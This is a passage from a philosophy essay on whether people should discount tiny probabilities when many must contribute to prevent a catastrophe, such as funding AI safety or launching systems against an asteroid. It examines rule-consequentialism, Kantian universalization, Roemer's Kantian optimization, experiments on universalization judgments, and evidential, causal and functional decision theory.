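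So rule-consequentialism gives people a reason to reject the first rule, but not necessarily to adopt the fourth, because the best rule may simply tell them to stop discounting. Someone evaluating the rules considers what everyone would achieve by following them, but a person who follows the rule of maximizing expected value can consider only the 5 in a billion that her own launch adds.

The last two rules differ on whether to pay the mugger, but Hooker's test doesn't favour the rule against paying. A 1 in 10 million chance of a thousand quadrillion happy days is worth 100 billion happy days in expectation. Teaching everyone to pay muggers would encourage more people to become muggers, and that harm counts against the rule under Hooker's test. But a large enough promise would outweigh it.

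A discounter who wants to refuse the mugger therefore has to apply her threshold to rules. She would reject a rule to pay him, because his promise is no more likely to be true if everyone accepts the rule. She would accept a rule to fund AI safety, because her threshold now applies to the donors' combined chance of success, which is above it. But she has added the threshold herself, since Hooker's test counts every probability, however small.

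A code for real people probably wouldn't tell them to maximize expected value in everyday life either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all consequentialists reject this as a general way to make decisions, because people often lack the necessary information, need time and effort to get it, and make biased calculations. Many also think that people would stop trusting one another if everyone broke promises whenever this seemed to do more good. Mistakes are especially likely with tiny probabilities. For example, someone who estimates a 1 in 10 billion chance as 1 in 10 million will overvalue a gift a thousandfold.

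It might be better to teach people to ignore tiny chances unless many people together can prevent a disaster. This rule is easy to remember, protects people from swindlers, leads the operators to launch, and is close to Collective Difference-Making. But on this defence, the principle is a rule of thumb whose value depends on how well people handle small probabilities and how hard it would be to teach them something better.

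### If everyone maximized expected value

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that a tiny chance of a sufficiently large benefit can be better than a guaranteed modest one. A common argument for maximizing expected value is that someone who takes the same gamble many times, with independent results, will almost certainly average close to its expected value. Monton objects that people live only once and make too few choices for their results to average out this way. Wilkinson replies that countless people's decisions determine how well the world goes. If all of them maximized expected value, he writes, that would seem to be "quite a good policy", since even very long shots eventually succeed if people take enough of them.

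As Kosonen points out, this works only if the chances are sufficiently independent. When each attempt has a small probability *p* of success, people need about 3/*p* independent attempts for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. With Shivani's probability of 1 in 10 billion, they would need about 30 billion attempts.

But Shivani isn't taking one of 30 billion independent gambles. On Kosonen's figures, the chance that there will be a catastrophe to prevent this century is 1 in 1,000, so the people who fund AI safety can't have a higher chance than that of preventing one, however many of them there are.

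Wilkinson's opening example has the same problem. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life, or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. Such computers might support infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The research can succeed only if the universe has the right structure, and Wilkinson says it probably doesn't. If it doesn't, the research will fail even if a billion people fund it. His policy is more likely to succeed if people take many unrelated long shots, because a success with one can make up for failures with others.

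Wilkinson suggests in a footnote that the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, which would provide enough repetitions for the average to match the expected value. But their gambles would still need to be independent. He also admits that someone may reasonably care more about how much good she actually does than about following a sensible policy for everyone, so he uses the remark only to weaken Monton's objection.

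### Who would grow the food?

If everyone worked full-time on existential risk, nobody would grow food, so Singer's test seems to forbid anyone to do this work. But the risks would remain if nobody did it, so the test also seems to forbid avoiding the work. Singer called the test "invertible" when the results would be bad if everyone did something and also bad if nobody did, and he held that it doesn't apply in such cases.

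A rule-consequentialist can instead use a conditional rule, such as one requiring people to work on a serious shared risk if they are well suited to the work and too few others are doing it. Everyone can accept this rule while most people continue to farm, teach or build houses. But a rule with too many conditions would be hard to teach and easy to evade.

Everyone could also give a little money. Kosonen's programmes for AI safety, pandemic prevention and asteroid detection would together cost about $252 billion. If the world's richest billion people shared the cost equally, they would pay about $252 each, or $280 if only 90% of them paid. A code might require more if larger programmes were worthwhile, but Shivani's share if everyone did their part may be much less than the $10,000 she is considering giving.

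### When few people accept the code

Hooker discusses a case in which ten people fall off a ship and ten people on deck can each easily throw lifejackets to them. If everyone on deck threw one, they would save everybody, but nine of them do nothing. A moral code designed for a society that generally accepts it seems to require the tenth person to throw only one lifejacket, even though it would be appalling if she stopped there.

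A code can also ask too much of people when few others accept it. Suppose again that 20 million systems must fire to stop the asteroid. If 90% of the operators accept the rule of always attempting, 27 million launch and are certain to succeed. If only 1% accept it, 300,000 people make a useless sacrifice. Hooker's forthcoming handbook chapter, *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, considers objections including utopianism, or excessive idealization.

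Hooker admits that 90% is somewhat arbitrary. Holly Smith points out that the results also depend on what the remaining people do. Suppose 90% of the operators in the original Asteroid ignore chances below one in a million. The chance of success is 26% if the other 10% launch, and zero if they stay at home too. Some rule-consequentialists avoid choosing a percentage by asking what would happen if society taught the code to everyone, knowing that some people wouldn't accept it, but they still have to predict how many would accept it.

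A better code would include instructions for when other people don't cooperate. It could, for example, require an operator to launch if she has good reason to expect 20 million launches, and otherwise to try to organize the others. This would work whether 90% or 1% of operators accepted it, but each operator would need to estimate how many others would launch. She would need much the same assurance as a team reasoner, which is a great deal in this version of Asteroid, though very little in the original.

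Partial acceptance raises a further problem for a discounter. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 donors follow the rule, their combined chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is 1 in 10 million, which is below a threshold of one in a million. She has to decide whether to consider that chance or the 1 in 100,000 chance that all the donors would have together. Hooker evaluates rules by what would happen if people generally accepted them, which favours the second figure. But the donors would have that chance only if far more of them gave than actually do.

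### The duty to prevent disaster

Hooker's code includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules. He uses it to answer the objection that rule-consequentialists would follow rules even when the result would obviously be terrible. The rule would also require the person on deck to keep throwing lifejackets.

A critic could say that if Shivani should fund AI safety because an AI catastrophe would be a disaster, she seems to need only this disaster clause and not the rest of the code. Hooker replies to a related worry, that the clause makes his theory equivalent to act-consequentialism, which judges every act by its consequences. He says the clause applies only when the difference in expected value is very large, whereas an act-consequentialist would break a promise for even a slight gain.

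It isn't clear whether this large difference has to come from one person's contribution or from the group's. Suppose it has to come from one person's. An operator's launch and Shivani's gift are each worth many lives in expectation. If that counts as a large difference, the clause tells both people to contribute, but for the same reason that an expected-value maximizer would. A discounter would say that neither contribution makes a difference worth counting, so the clause gives the discounter a duty only if it covers disasters that people can prevent together.

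Rule-consequentialists can choose between these readings by asking which would have better results if people generally accepted it. If the operators ignore tiny chances, they launch only on the second reading. If they count tiny chances, they launch on either. The second reading is therefore safer, at least in this case. The clause then determines what each operator should do, but the theory still explains why the code should contain the clause and how people should understand it.

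Hooker argues that the burden of teaching everyone the disaster rule limits how much it can demand. Kaczmarek (2017), in *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up*, denies that this limit applies to reducing existential risk. Kaczmarek may be right, because on Kosonen's figures the billion-dollar AI programme would save about 120 million lives in expectation. It could therefore justify a demanding rule even if teaching that rule were as bad as losing tens of millions of lives.

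Kaczmarek doesn't think this creates a serious problem for the theory, because removing persistent global harms would significantly improve humanity's chances of long-run survival. He expects people's lives to get better as a result. If malaria is one of those harms, Shivani's two options may conflict less than they seem to, though we would still need to show how much bednets reduce existential risk.

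The best code also depends on what people can still achieve. In *From Brad to worse*, Mulgan asks how rule-consequentialism would apply to very bad futures, including one in which extinction is imminent and unavoidable. Teaching people a rule to prevent extinction would accomplish nothing in that future, so the best code would not include it.

### Why follow a code that others ignore?

Rule-consequentialism also faces the objection that no individual chooses the rules everyone follows. Someone who changes how she makes decisions to suit an imagined case in which everyone does the same may even expect worse results by her own standards.

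Critics make a similar point when they call rule-consequentialism incoherent, because it selects rules for their good consequences and then forbids some acts that would have better consequences. Hooker replies that a rule-consequentialist needn't aim above all to do the most good. She may instead want to act in ways she can defend impartially, and believe that following the best rules lets her do so.

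This reply suits an operator who wants to be able to justify herself to the others better than it suits Shivani, who began by asking how to do as much good as possible. Hooker acknowledges that his reply is less secure if the case for rule-consequentialism starts from a commitment to good consequences. He prefers to argue that the theory gives the best impartial explanation of moral rules that people already find convincing. Shivani could accept that argument, but she would then have to accept that morality doesn't always require doing the most good.

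Some philosophers defend rule-consequentialism by appealing to the rules everyone would choose under fair conditions. If the operators met before the asteroid appeared, they would surely prefer a rule that gave them a 95% chance of survival to one that gave them none. But Shivani has made no agreement with the other donors, and it is hard to see why a hypothetical one should change how she treats a 1 in 10 billion chance.

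A discounter could accept a weaker version of the test, in which collective failure counts against a way of making decisions but doesn't rule it out. Hardly any theory would pass in every contrived case, but ignoring small chances causes failures in more ordinary cases too, wherever many people have to make small contributions to prevent something terrible. Even someone who doesn't accept Hooker's theory of right and wrong therefore has a reason to look for a better rule.

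## Kantian universalization and imperfect duties

Immanuel Kant also asks people to imagine everyone acting as they do. His formula of universal law, in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), tells people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will to become universal laws. He is asking whether a rational person could want to carry out her plan in a world where everyone else did the same, whereas a rule-consequentialist would ask how good the results would be.

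A maxim is a personal policy of the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* follows Onora O'Neill and John Rawls in treating Kant's formula of universal law as a four-step procedure.

1. State the maxim you propose to act on.
2. Imagine it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances has to act as you do.
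3. Ask whether your maxim is even conceivable in such a world.
4. If it is, ask whether you could rationally will to act on it there.

A maxim that fails the third step involves a contradiction in conception. One that fails the fourth involves a contradiction in the will.

### The false promise and the refusal to help

Kant's example of the first failure is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, so he is imagining a world in which people both do and don't rely on promises. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard defends the interpretation that the contradiction is between the law and the man's purpose. If he wills the law, he also wills the failure of his own plan, because a false promise would no longer get him the money.

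The second failure involves a prosperous man who sees others struggling and decides neither to harm them nor to help them. A world in which nobody helps anybody is conceivable, but he can't rationally will it, because he may need help one day and the law would deprive him of it. Kant assumes that everyone necessarily wills their own happiness, and that a rational person who wills an end also wills the necessary means that are available.

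### Refusing to contribute to common safety

A discounter's maxim might be "I will not contribute to common safety when my own contribution is very unlikely to matter, so that I can use my money or time for something else." This maxim passes the first test. If everyone followed it, then at least until a disaster happened, people could still spend their money on other things, even though dangers that take many people to prevent would go unchecked.

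The result changes if her purpose is to enjoy the safety that others provide without contributing herself. If everyone did that, there would be no safety to enjoy, so on Korsgaard's interpretation the maxim contradicts itself in the same way as the false promise. The operators in Asteroid aren't free riders of this kind, and neither is Shivani, who wants to buy bednets.

The second test is harder for the operators to pass. If they all ignore chances below one in a million, the asteroid hits. An operator has to survive to get anything she wants from life, and she almost certainly won't survive unless other people launch. She therefore can't rationally will that they all refuse to launch. Kant's prosperous man may hope never to need help, but nobody is rich or hardy enough to do without protection from a large asteroid.

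Whether an operator can will the maxim as a universal law also depends on how small a chance it allows them to ignore. If the operators hold back only when a launch would add less than 1 in 50 million to the chance of success, about 16 million of them launch and the Earth has about an 80% chance of survival. An operator might be able to will that.

Shivani's case is less clear. If 100,000 donors pay for the AI safety programme, each gives $10,000 and reduces her own risk of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. A self-interested donor would find this worthwhile only if she valued her own life at $1 billion or more. If all 8 billion people shared the cost, each would pay 12.5 cents for the same reduction, or $12,500 per life. Universal refusal would then be a bad deal for almost everyone, but that alone doesn't make it a contradiction. An older donor may also need the programme less if she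 expects to die before most of the century's risk arrives.

The argument works better against a broader maxim of never contributing to any common protection. Everyone depends on some such protection, whether against fires, floods, epidemics or war, so no one can will that nobody provides it. But this supports a general duty to contribute to common safety, not a duty to fund one particular programme.

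### Adopting an end

Kant calls a duty perfect if it allows no exceptions for a person's inclinations. Maxims that can't be conceived as universal laws violate perfect duties. Maxims that can be conceived but not willed as universal laws violate imperfect duties, which require people to adopt an end but leave them latitude in how they pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Thomas Hill in saying that an imperfect duty requires at least doing something "sometimes and to some extent".

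If common safety is such an end, Shivani has a reason to contribute to it without estimating her marginal probability of preventing a catastrophe. She only has to see that people need protection, that providing it takes many contributions, and that she can afford to make one. Kant's prosperous man likewise gives up his policy of never helping without first calculating his chance of rescuing somebody.

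A discounter may object that this only hides the problem. In Kant's view, willing an end involves committing oneself to it, not just wishing for it, and therefore taking means to achieve it. If she treats her gift's chance of success as zero, she may deny that the gift is a means to safety. One answer is that the means is the whole programme, which her gift helps to pay for. Like Nefsky's account of helping, this answer is more convincing for one large project than for Asteroid, although launching is still the only means the operator has.

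The duty doesn't settle how much Shivani should give or which risk she should try to reduce. She could give $10,000 to AI safety or $100 to asteroid detection, or volunteer to help her town prepare for epidemics. She could also spend this year's money on bednets, since helping people in need is an imperfect duty too. But if she never did anything for common safety, it would be hard to believe that she had adopted it as an end.

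Taxes may count toward fulfilling the imperfect duty. Parfit (2002) points out in *What We Could Rationally Will* that most people would vote for a law forcing everyone, including themselves, to pay taxes. Someone who votes for a tax that funds pandemic prevention is pursuing prevention as an end, but it is less clear that someone who pays the tax only to avoid a fine has adopted that end.

The latitude that imperfect duties allow is dangerous in an emergency. If each operator takes "sometimes" to mean one occasion in ten and decides independently, about 3 million launch and the chance of success is only 26%. But the operators get only one opportunity to stop this asteroid, and an operator who passes it up has not served that end even sometimes. A Kantian can therefore say that an operator has much less latitude than Shivani, who can give in many different years and to many different causes.

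### Roemer's Kantian optimization

In *How We Cooperate*, the economist John Roemer (2019) uses a related idea to explain cooperation. He argues that cooperating players take the actions they would like others to take, which he calls Kantian optimization. He changes how the players choose rather than making them altruistic.

The definition is simplest in a symmetric game, in which all the players have the same options and payoffs. Let *V*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) be one player's payoff when the *n* players choose *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. In a simple Kantian equilibrium, everyone chooses the same action *x*\*, where

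*V*(*x*\*, …, *x*\*) ≥ *V*(*x*, …, *x*) for every available action *x*.

Suppose four neighbours are building a flood bank. Each hour that anyone works is worth 1 to each of them. A neighbour who works *x* hours has a payoff equal to the total hours worked by all four minus *x*²/2, which is subtracted because each hour is more tiring than the last.

If she takes the others' hours as fixed, working one more hour after *x* hours adds 1 to her payoff, but the effort subtracts about *x*, so she stops after one hour, whatever the others do. If everyone works *x* hours, her payoff is 4*x* − *x*²/2, which is highest at four hours, so that is how long she would like everyone to work.

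| Hours worked | Payoff to the first neighbour | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| All work 1 (Nash equilibrium) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| All work 4 (Kantian equilibrium) | 8 | 8 |
| The first works 4, the others 1 | −1 | 6.5 |
| The first works 1, the others 4 | 12.5 | 5 |

A theorem in Roemer (2018) covers this case. If each player's payoff always rises with the others' contributions, a Kantian equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. For a symmetric game, the proof takes three steps.

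1. Suppose some other list of contributions were better for somebody and worse for nobody. Let *m* be the largest contribution on it, and consider the player who makes it.
2. If everyone else's contribution were also *m*, she would do at least as well as on that list, and strictly better if anyone had been contributing less.
3. But she can't do better with everyone at *m* than with everyone at *x*\*. So nobody was contributing less, and the list has everyone at *m*. Then nobody does better than at *x*\*, which contradicts the assumption.

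The method gives the answers that seemed obvious in earlier games. Players in Hi-Lo choose Hi, the two fishers take moderate catches, and Whiff and Poof both push. Operators whose launches cost almost nothing all launch.

Kantian universalization does worse when the best plan gives different people different tasks. If each launch is as bad as losing 300 lives, and operators can choose only between launching and not launching, none of them will launch. This doesn't happen if they can also choose to launch with a probability of about one third.

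Real contributors also differ in wealth and in what they care about. When players differ, a simple Kantian equilibrium usually doesn't exist, so Roemer uses a multiplicative version, in which no player would want everyone's contribution to rise or fall by the same proportion. A donor would ask whether she would like all donors, not just herself, to give 10% more.

Universalizing helps Shivani with the screening question but not with the weighing question. It gives her a reason to compare the donors' combined chance with her threshold, but imagining that everyone acts as she does multiplies the benefits of AI safety and of bednets by the same factor.

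### Experiments on "what if everyone did that?"

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tests whether people actually judge acts this way. It studies threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do.

They proposed that people imagine everyone feeling free to act, not everyone acting. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to. What matters is the number who would act if they felt free to, *n*. In the model, the probability that someone judges the act acceptable is

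1 / (1 + e^(τ[*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)] + β)),

where *U*(0) is how well things go if nobody acts and *U*(*n*) is how well they go if all the interested people act. The number τ measures how strongly that difference affects the judgment, and β measures a general leaning towards approval or disapproval.

In the main experiment, about 600 participants read about a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish. A new hook catches more fish, but the fish will die out if more than seven people use it. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so he will do no harm by using it. When the others had no interest in the hook, 76% of participants thought John could use it. When the others wanted to use it but held back to protect the fish, only 44% did.

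A second experiment, with 250 participants, tested whether people were simply copying the others' disapproval. All the others wanted the hook but had decided against it because they were committed to traditional fishing. When overuse would have killed off the fish, 51% of participants thought John could use the hook, compared with 93% when any number of people could have used it safely.

In a third experiment, John now ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it. Universal use would not have hurt his business or defeated his purpose, yet people's approval fell from 71% when the fishermen had no interest in the oil to 42% when they did. Participants seemed to care about everyone's welfare, which is closer to rule-consequentialism than to Korsgaard's Kantian test.

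Not everyone reasoned this way. When Levine and colleagues varied the number of interested people in a fourth experiment, 55% of participants always approved of John using the hook and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the number at which the fish would die out. In a study of 191 children aged 4 to 11, most of those who heard two such stories gave the same answer to both. In their answers to the first story they heard, children were more likely to approve when nobody else wanted to act.

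Later work studies rule-breaking. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, showed 49 people clips from 39 versions of a video game in which one of eight characters leaves a queue for water. Participants had to imagine for themselves what would happen if everyone left the queue. The simulated result of everyone leaving helped predict the judgments of 64% of them, and many also considered the harm or benefit that the one character actually caused. A preprint, *How universal is universalization*, reports that this kind of reasoning affected judgments in all 20 countries studied, though to varying degrees. *How do People Universalize* compares models of how people imagine such complicated outcomes.

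The model applies to Asteroid if we treat staying at home as the tempting act. When 20 million systems must fire, everyone can safely feel free to stay at home if no more than 10 million would do so. Most people already feel free not to help reduce existential risk, and most don't contribute. But the experiments concern people who refrain from a harmful act, so they don't show whether participants would expect someone to make a useless sacrifice. Nor does the fact that some people judge this way establish that they are right.

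### Choosing the maxim

Levine and colleagues point out that one act can fall under many principles. When John uses the hook on 17 July, the principle might be that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may, or that everybody may on that date. Shivani could likewise will a law that people called Shivani keep their money, since it would affect hardly anyone. Kantians can reply that a maxim has to be the policy a person acts on, and that Shivani's name plays no part in her reasoning.

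Sincere maxims are a bigger problem for the universalization test. An operator who stays at home only when enough others are launching can will that everyone do the same, just as Lyons found with Singer's test. Shivani might honestly describe her policy as giving money where it will most reliably save lives. If the AI programme would reduce everyone's risk by only 1 in 100,000, she may well be able to will that everyone follow that policy, though the operators could not will this.

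The discounter's maxim of ignoring tiny chances is also so broad that whether she can universalize it depends on the case. She can will that everyone refuse Pascal's mugger, because nobody depends on others to pay him, but she can't will that every operator stay at home. The maxim seems to pass in both cases if she adds an exception for disasters that many people can prevent together.

Parfit (2017) proposes dropping maxims, in the sense of policies, and asking what all of us could rationally will instead of what each of us could. As Le Pargneux (2025) explains in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, under Parfit's Kantian contractualism everyone should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. This addresses the case of the older donor who expects to escape the worst of the risk. She might be able to will that nobody fund AI safety, but a young person with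 decades at stake might not. Parfit also argues that the best version of this view is a form of rule-consequentialism, because it leads to the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. A discounter who follows him is therefore back to comparing rules and still has to decide how general they should be.

### When the others refrain

Willing a law doesn't make anyone else obey it. The neighbour who works four hours while the others work one gets a payoff of −1, when she could have had 3.5 by working one hour. Kantian optimization gives good results when the others reason the same way. *Experiment-Inspired Comments on John Roemer's Theory of Cooperation* (Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, 2017) discusses trust and solidarity as parts of the theory. An operator who launches when 20 million systems must fire takes the same risk as the neighbour.

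An imperfect duty is more flexible, because a person who has adopted an end can choose means that suit the circumstances. If too few operators are willing to launch, she can try to organize them or look for another way to protect people, but the others' refusal doesn't excuse her giving up the end. The universal law test doesn't settle how much more or less she should do because they refuse, which is a question of fair shares.

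### A duty instead of a probability

Kant's test gives Shivani no reason to treat her gift as having a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. She can accept the duty and continue to ignore her own 1 in 10 billion chance. She then doesn't have to explain why the group's probability should affect her choice, because that probability isn't her reason for giving.

But once she has done something for common safety, she can't use the duty to decide whether her next $10,000 would do more good there or in bednets. Under the duty, AI safety and asteroid detection are equally acceptable ways of serving the end, although on Kosonen's figures the AI programme is about 3 million times as likely to prevent a catastrophe. If she wants to serve the end well, she has to compare those probabilities, and she must again decide whether to use her own chance of preventing a catastrophe or the group's.

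## Correlated decisions among people who reason alike

Shivani's choice may be evidence of what other donors will choose, even though she can't make them give. If 100,000 people are considering the same arguments for AI safety and she finds the arguments persuasive, others probably will too. Decision theorists disagree about whether this evidence should affect what she does.

According to evidential decision theory, she should choose the act whose expected outcome is best, given that she performs it. According to causal decision theory, she should count only the consequences she expects her act to cause. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, gives the two kinds of expected value for an act *A* with possible outcomes *O*₁ to *O*ₙ as follows.

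- Evidential expected value: the sum of P(*O*ᵢ | *A*) × V(*O*ᵢ)
- Causal expected value: the sum of P(*A* ⇒ *O*ᵢ) × V(*O*ᵢ)

V is the value of an outcome. P(*O*ᵢ | *A*) is the probability of the outcome given that she does *A*, and *A* ⇒ *O*ᵢ means the outcome would occur if she were to do *A*. P(*O*ᵢ | *A*) and P(*A* ⇒ *O*ᵢ) differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

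*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. Both know they reason alike, but they choose in separate rooms and can't communicate. In each pair of payoffs, the agent's is listed first.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

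A causal decision theorist defects, because she can't influence her twin and gets an extra $1,000 by defecting, whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because if she cooperates, her twin almost certainly does too, and each gets $1,000,000.

An evidential decision theorist may cooperate even if the other player isn't an exact copy of her. Let *d* be the probability that the other player cooperates if she does, minus the probability that he cooperates if she defects. She can expect to get 1,000,000 × *d* − 1,000 dollars more by cooperating than by defecting, so she cooperates whenever *d* is above 0.001, which requires only a slight correlation between their choices.

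### From one copy to 100,000 donors

Kosonen suggests that evidential decision theory could justify something close to Collective Difference-Making, because someone who accepts the theory should reason as if she were choosing for everyone relevantly similar to her. How close it comes depends on *d*.

Suppose *N* people can each make a contribution that adds *p* to the chance of preventing a catastrophe. If one of them contributes, she adds *p* herself. Each of the other *N* − 1 people is also more likely to contribute, by *d*, than if she had held back, so she can expect (*N* − 1)*d* more contributions from them. The group's chance of success is therefore higher, given that she contributes, by

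*p*[1 + (*N* − 1)*d*].

This is her marginal probability if *d* is 0, and the group's whole chance of success, *Np*, if *d* is 1. For Shivani, *p* is 1 in 10 billion and *N* is 100,000.

| *d* | Difference in the chance of preventing an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.001 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 0.1 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

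If Shivani ignores chances below one in a million, the correlation *d* must be at least about 0.1 for her gift to count. At 0.01, the relevant chance is a thousand times larger than her own but still a tenth of her threshold.

The operators in Asteroid need a much weaker correlation. If nobody else would launch when an operator stays at home, a *d* of 3 in 10 million brings the chance up to one in a million. If about half of the others would launch anyway, each extra launch adds less, but a *d* of about 1.5 in a million is enough. Evidential decision theory therefore supports launching even if the operators' decisions are almost unrelated. Shivani needs a stronger correlation because her group's total chance of success is only ten times her threshold.

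### How much one choice reveals about the others

Shivani could treat herself as a random member of the group and her own choice as one more observation of how its members behave. Suppose she initially thinks that every possible proportion of givers, from none to all, is equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, if she has seen *k* out of *n* people give, the probability that the next person gives is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After she counts her own choice, this becomes (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 3) if she gives and (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 3) if she doesn't. The difference is

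*d* = 1/(*n* + 3).

If she has seen nobody else choose, *d* is one third, which is more than enough. In the version of Asteroid where 20 million operators must launch, an operator who knows nothing about the others would put the group's chance of success at one in three. If she updates on her own choice in this way, the chance is about 56% given that she launches and 11% given that she stays at home.

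But her own choice quickly becomes weaker evidence as she learns what other people chose. After she has seen seven others choose, *d* is 0.1, which is barely enough for Shivani. After 97 it is 0.01, and after a thousand it is about 0.001. Shivani can find out roughly how much people give to AI safety, so one more donor's decision, even her own, should hardly change her expectations.

The correlation could be stronger among people who think as Shivani does. Suppose that some donors would always decide as she does and that her choice is no evidence of what the rest will do. She would need about 10,000 of these counterparts to reach one in a million. Many donors to AI safety have probably read similar arguments, but they differ in how much they trust small probabilities, how they compare AI with other causes and what else they want to do with their money. It would be surprising if a tenth of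 them always decided as she does.

Kosonen accepts that evidential decision theory favours doing nothing if an operator's choice is only weak evidence about the others' choices. The theory therefore supports the group's standpoint only when the members are similar enough, and how similar they have to be depends on the threshold.

### When a donor already knows her motives

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, and people without the lesion have a 1% chance of the cancer. A causal decision theorist who enjoys smoking therefore smokes. On the usual reading of evidential decision theory, one should refrain, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. This seems foolish, since refraining doesn't lower anyone's risk of cancer.

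Evidential decision theorists can reply that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke. Someone who notices that desire in herself already has evidence that she has the lesion, so she learns nothing more about her health from lighting a cigarette. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit a version of it to Ellery Eells.

The defence makes evidential decision theory more plausible but less useful to Shivani. Her choice may be correlated with other donors' choices because they all care about future generations, have money to spare or trust the same researchers. She can know this about herself before she decides. If these are the traits she shares with the other donors, she already has most of the relevant evidence, and *d* may be close to zero once she takes them into account.

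The evidence is harder to eliminate in the twin's case. The agent may know all her own motives and still not know what she will conclude from them, and her twin will reach the same conclusion. However, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence can also lead an evidential decision theorist to give the causal answer in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box only if she expects the agent to leave a sure $1,000 behind. David Lewis showed that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the twin's dilemma.

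So the correlation that matters to Shivani is the one that remains once she knows her own values, beliefs and inclinations. It is likely to be much smaller than the overall tendency of similar people to support similar charities, especially if she already leans strongly towards one option.

### Voters who take their own choice as a sign

People sometimes choose an act because it is a sign of a good outcome. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some heard that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others heard that they tolerate it worse. Participants' tolerance changed in the direction they had heard was a sign of a long life, although changing how long they kept an arm in the water wouldn't make them live longer.

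Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment is closer to Shivani's problem. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Only one of the theories allowed participants to imagine that their voting would induce like-minded people to vote. Participants who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote, even though a single vote had the same causal effect under both.

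This suggests that some people treat their own choice as a sign of what others will do. It doesn't show that they are right to do so, and the paper's subtitle refers to the "voter's illusion". Also, the participants only reported what they would do in an imaginary election.

In real elections, people's expectations about who will win are related to their preferences. Delavande and Manski (2011) analysed survey data on the 2008 US presidential election and several statewide elections in 2010. Committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30 percent in how likely they thought each candidate was to win. They may have assumed that other people were like them, but wishful thinking or different sources of news could produce the same pattern. This gap gives Shivani a reason to distrust a strong feeling that most donors will see things her way. It isn't an estimate of *d*,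 which compares what one person should expect if she acts with what she should expect if she doesn't.

### Superrationality and shared procedures

Douglas Hofstadter assumed that *d* is 1 instead of estimating it. In a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, he described "superrational" players, who assume that all rational people facing the same problem will reach the same answer. Each player then only has to work out which answer would be best if everyone gave it. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, that answer is to cooperate.

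The method is close to Roemer's Kantian optimization, but a superrational player uses it because she expects the others to do as she does, whereas a Kantian asks what she would like everyone to do.

Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each. The six who cooperated earned $15 each. Each friend would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated, but a superrational player who expected that would have been wrong.

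Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, which relies on how each person actually decides rather than on this assumption about rational people. They treat a decision as the output of a procedure that more than one person may be following. An agent should ask which output would have the best results if everyone using the procedure acted on it. The agent facing her twin cooperates because, if their shared procedure led to defection, both would defect.

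They illustrate the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, both give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, and neither has to influence the other. If both also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and repainting one wouldn't change the other. Similarly, the lesion doesn't depend on how a smoker reasons, so a functional decision theorist smokes. She cooperates with her twin but avoids the mistake that evidential decision theory seems to involve.

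This also gives her an answer to the tickle defence. Knowing her own motives may remove the evidence her choice provides, but she and her twin are still using the same procedure.

For Shivani, however, functional decision theory probably reduces the number of donors who count. Someone who gives to AI safety because a friend asked him to isn't following her procedure, even if his gifts are correlated with hers. She would still need about 10,000 donors whose decisions depend on the same reasoning. Two donors can accept the same argument but stop thinking about it at different points, and it isn't clear how similar their reasoning has to be for both to count.

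Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a more basic difficulty. If a procedure leads to cooperation, it does so as a matter of logic, so asking what would happen if it led to defection is like asking what would happen if 6,288 and 1,048 had a different sum. They have no satisfactory general method for answering such questions, which they call their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory, but they point out that mathematicians reason about unproven claims that may turn out to be contradictory. The answer seems obvious for exact copies even without a general method, but a person deciding alongside 100,000 different donors would need one to know how many of their decisions to treat as linked to her own.

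### The Evidentialist's Wager

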